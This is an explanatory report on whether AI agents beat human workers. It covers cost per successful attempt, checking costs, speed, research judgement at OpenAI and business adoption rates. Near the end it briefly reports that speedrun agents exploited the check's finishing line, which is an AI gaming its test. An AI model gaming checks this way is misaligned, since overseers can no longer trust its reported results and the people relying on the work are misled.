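The newer model is cheaper per successful attempt because it fails less often. Once a person has to check each attempt, most of the cost is the checker's time, so reliability matters more than token prices.

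Longer time horizons would mean little for automation if they required developers to spend ever more on each attempt. Redwood Research tested this on METR's data by dividing the average cost of an AI's successful attempts at a task by the cost of paying a person to do it. At each leading model's 50% horizon, this ratio had not risen from one model to the next, and longer tasks did not have higher ratios than shorter ones. Even with AI spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, or about $14 for a task that costs $450 in wages, horizons doubled about every three months.

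This is strong evidence that computing costs are not what prevents AI from replacing people on benchmark tasks. It does not include the cost of checking the results or of cleaning up after failures. Suppose a person would charge h for a task, and takes over whenever the agent fails. Delegating saves money only if

cost of the attempt + cost of checking < success rate × h

For a three-hour task at $150 an hour, h is $450.

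| Success rate | Most that the attempt and the check may cost | Longest worthwhile check if the attempt is free |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $113 | 45 minutes |
| 46% | $207 | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| 79% | $356 | 2 hours 22 minutes |

At OpenAI's 46% success rate, an agent can easily pay for itself if a researcher needs only twenty minutes to check the result. But undetected errors can cancel the saving. If the researcher misses one failure in ten and each missed failure costs $5,000, the expected loss is $270 a task, so delegation would lose money even if the agent and the checks were free. The risk is realistic, because TechRadar reports that work OpenAI's agents appear to have completed can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

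OpenAI's staff evidently value agents highly. At the prices customers pay, the median researcher's daily use cost $600 in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. At $150 an hour, a researcher's eight-hour day costs $1,200. iXBT reports that agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day in October, so an hour of agent time cost very roughly $53, about a third of the human wage. That would be a bargain if an agent produced as much in an hour as a person does, but agents spend some of that time on failed attempts. OpenAI also pays less than customers do for its own models, so its staff may use agents for jobs that would not be worth $53 an hour to a customer.

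### Speed

An agent usually finishes an attempt sooner than a person, and it can work overnight. OpenAI calculated that the leading models completed GDPval tasks about a hundred times as fast as the experts, counting only the models' running time. One person can also run several agents in parallel. In October, two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four running at once during their busiest periods.

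As with cost, the time until somebody has a correct result is a better measure than the time per attempt. Four agents that each return a result every hour give one researcher four results an hour to check. If each check takes 20 minutes, the researcher can check only three, and faster agents would not help. Easy checks remove this limit, which may be one reason coding with automatic tests has changed faster than other work.

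On hard problems, AI is not always faster than a person, even before counting the time spent checking its work. Claude Opus 4.8 found its 1.5% improvement to the speedrun in a run of up to five days. At 16 hours for each 1%, a skilled contributor would have needed about 24 hours of work, or three working days. The comparison is rough, because METR's set-up was inefficient and the contributors' hours may be underestimates. But an agent that tries hundreds of small variations can easily take longer than a person who knows which one to try.

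### Judgement and unclear tasks

OpenAI's researchers still consider themselves better than their agents at deciding which variations are worth trying. Infobae reports that they say the agents lack "research taste" and sometimes produce "AI slop" that needs close review before anybody builds on it. The researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea they named, and the models only helped carry those ideas out.

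Some of the same group said they developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in two other areas, later training and safety monitoring, still attributed all the ideas to people. These are a few employees' recollections of their own work, and people may give themselves too much credit. Even so, the change suggests that the need for human judgement is not permanent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

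The same employees already prefer AI to some human help. In a small internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with OpenAI's newest model than with a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. In another survey, the median answer was that a team should give up 40% of its staff to keep its coding agents for three months. Respondents didn't have to act on their answers. AI could also still be worse than people at judgement, because a researcher who already has good judgement may want help working quickly more than a second opinion.

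### How many firms use it

Outside the AI companies, adoption has grown much more slowly than capability. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. That share became 2.6 times as large, while METR's 50% horizon for the leading models became 45 times as long over roughly the same period. The Bureau has since asked about a wider range of uses, so its later figures are higher but not comparable.

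The two numbers could not have grown equally, because a share that starts at 3.7% can rise at most 27-fold. The survey also counts each firm once, whatever its size. Still, the contrast is a reason not to use benchmark trends to predict how soon workplaces will change. Within OpenAI, where staff know the models well and do not pay for them, agent time per researcher grew 11-fold between May and October 2026. A typical firm has to find suitable tasks, connect the AI to its records and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

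Slow adoption is only weak evidence that AI is not a dominant improvement, because products with clear advantages have taken decades to spread. Heavy use doesn't prove dominance. OpenAI's researchers give agents many tasks that the agents fail more often than not, which is sensible when an attempt takes little effort and failures are easy to spot.

### Where AI dominates and what it may match last

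Dominance has to be judged task by task, and on present evidence AI passes the test only for part of skilled work.

| Kind of work | Where AI is ahead | Where people are ahead | Is AI dominant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks with an automatic check, such as small coding jobs | cost, speed | little, once the result has passed | often |
| Documents and analysis from a complete brief | cost and speed before review, often quality | predictability | for buyers who can check cheaply |
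| Research engineering that takes hours | cost and speed of each attempt | reliability | no |
| Improving a system that experts have already refined | small budgets | large budgets, ideas that work elsewhere | no |
| Deciding what to work on | number of suggestions | choosing among them | no |

In the first row, the check makes up for poor reliability, since a failed attempt costs only a few cents and takes a few minutes. The check gives less protection when agents can exploit it, as the speedrun agents did with its finishing line.

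A job usually combines work from several of these rows. If AI did 60% of an engineer's work without taking any of the engineer's time, and the rest took as long as before, the engineer could produce at most 2.5 times as much, because the remaining 40% would fill the whole day. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI gives a similar caution: hard-to-automate tasks may hold back research as they become a larger share of the work.

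A dominant technology has to match the incumbent on every attribute, and for AI the last one will probably be reliability on long, unclear tasks. AI became cheaper and faster than people per attempt early on. Its quality has risen quickly on well-described tasks, which developers can score. Vague assignments that take weeks give developers few scores to train on, and an early misunderstanding can spoil all the work that follows. This order could still change if models learn to recognise when they are likely to be wrong and ask for help, because people could then rely on them for long projects before their mistakes become rare.

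METR's measure would show one version of this crossover. An expenditure horizon exists only while an agent runs out of improvements sooner than people do. If agents kept finding improvements at the human rate no matter how much money they had, the two lines would never meet, and people would not be the better buy at any budget.
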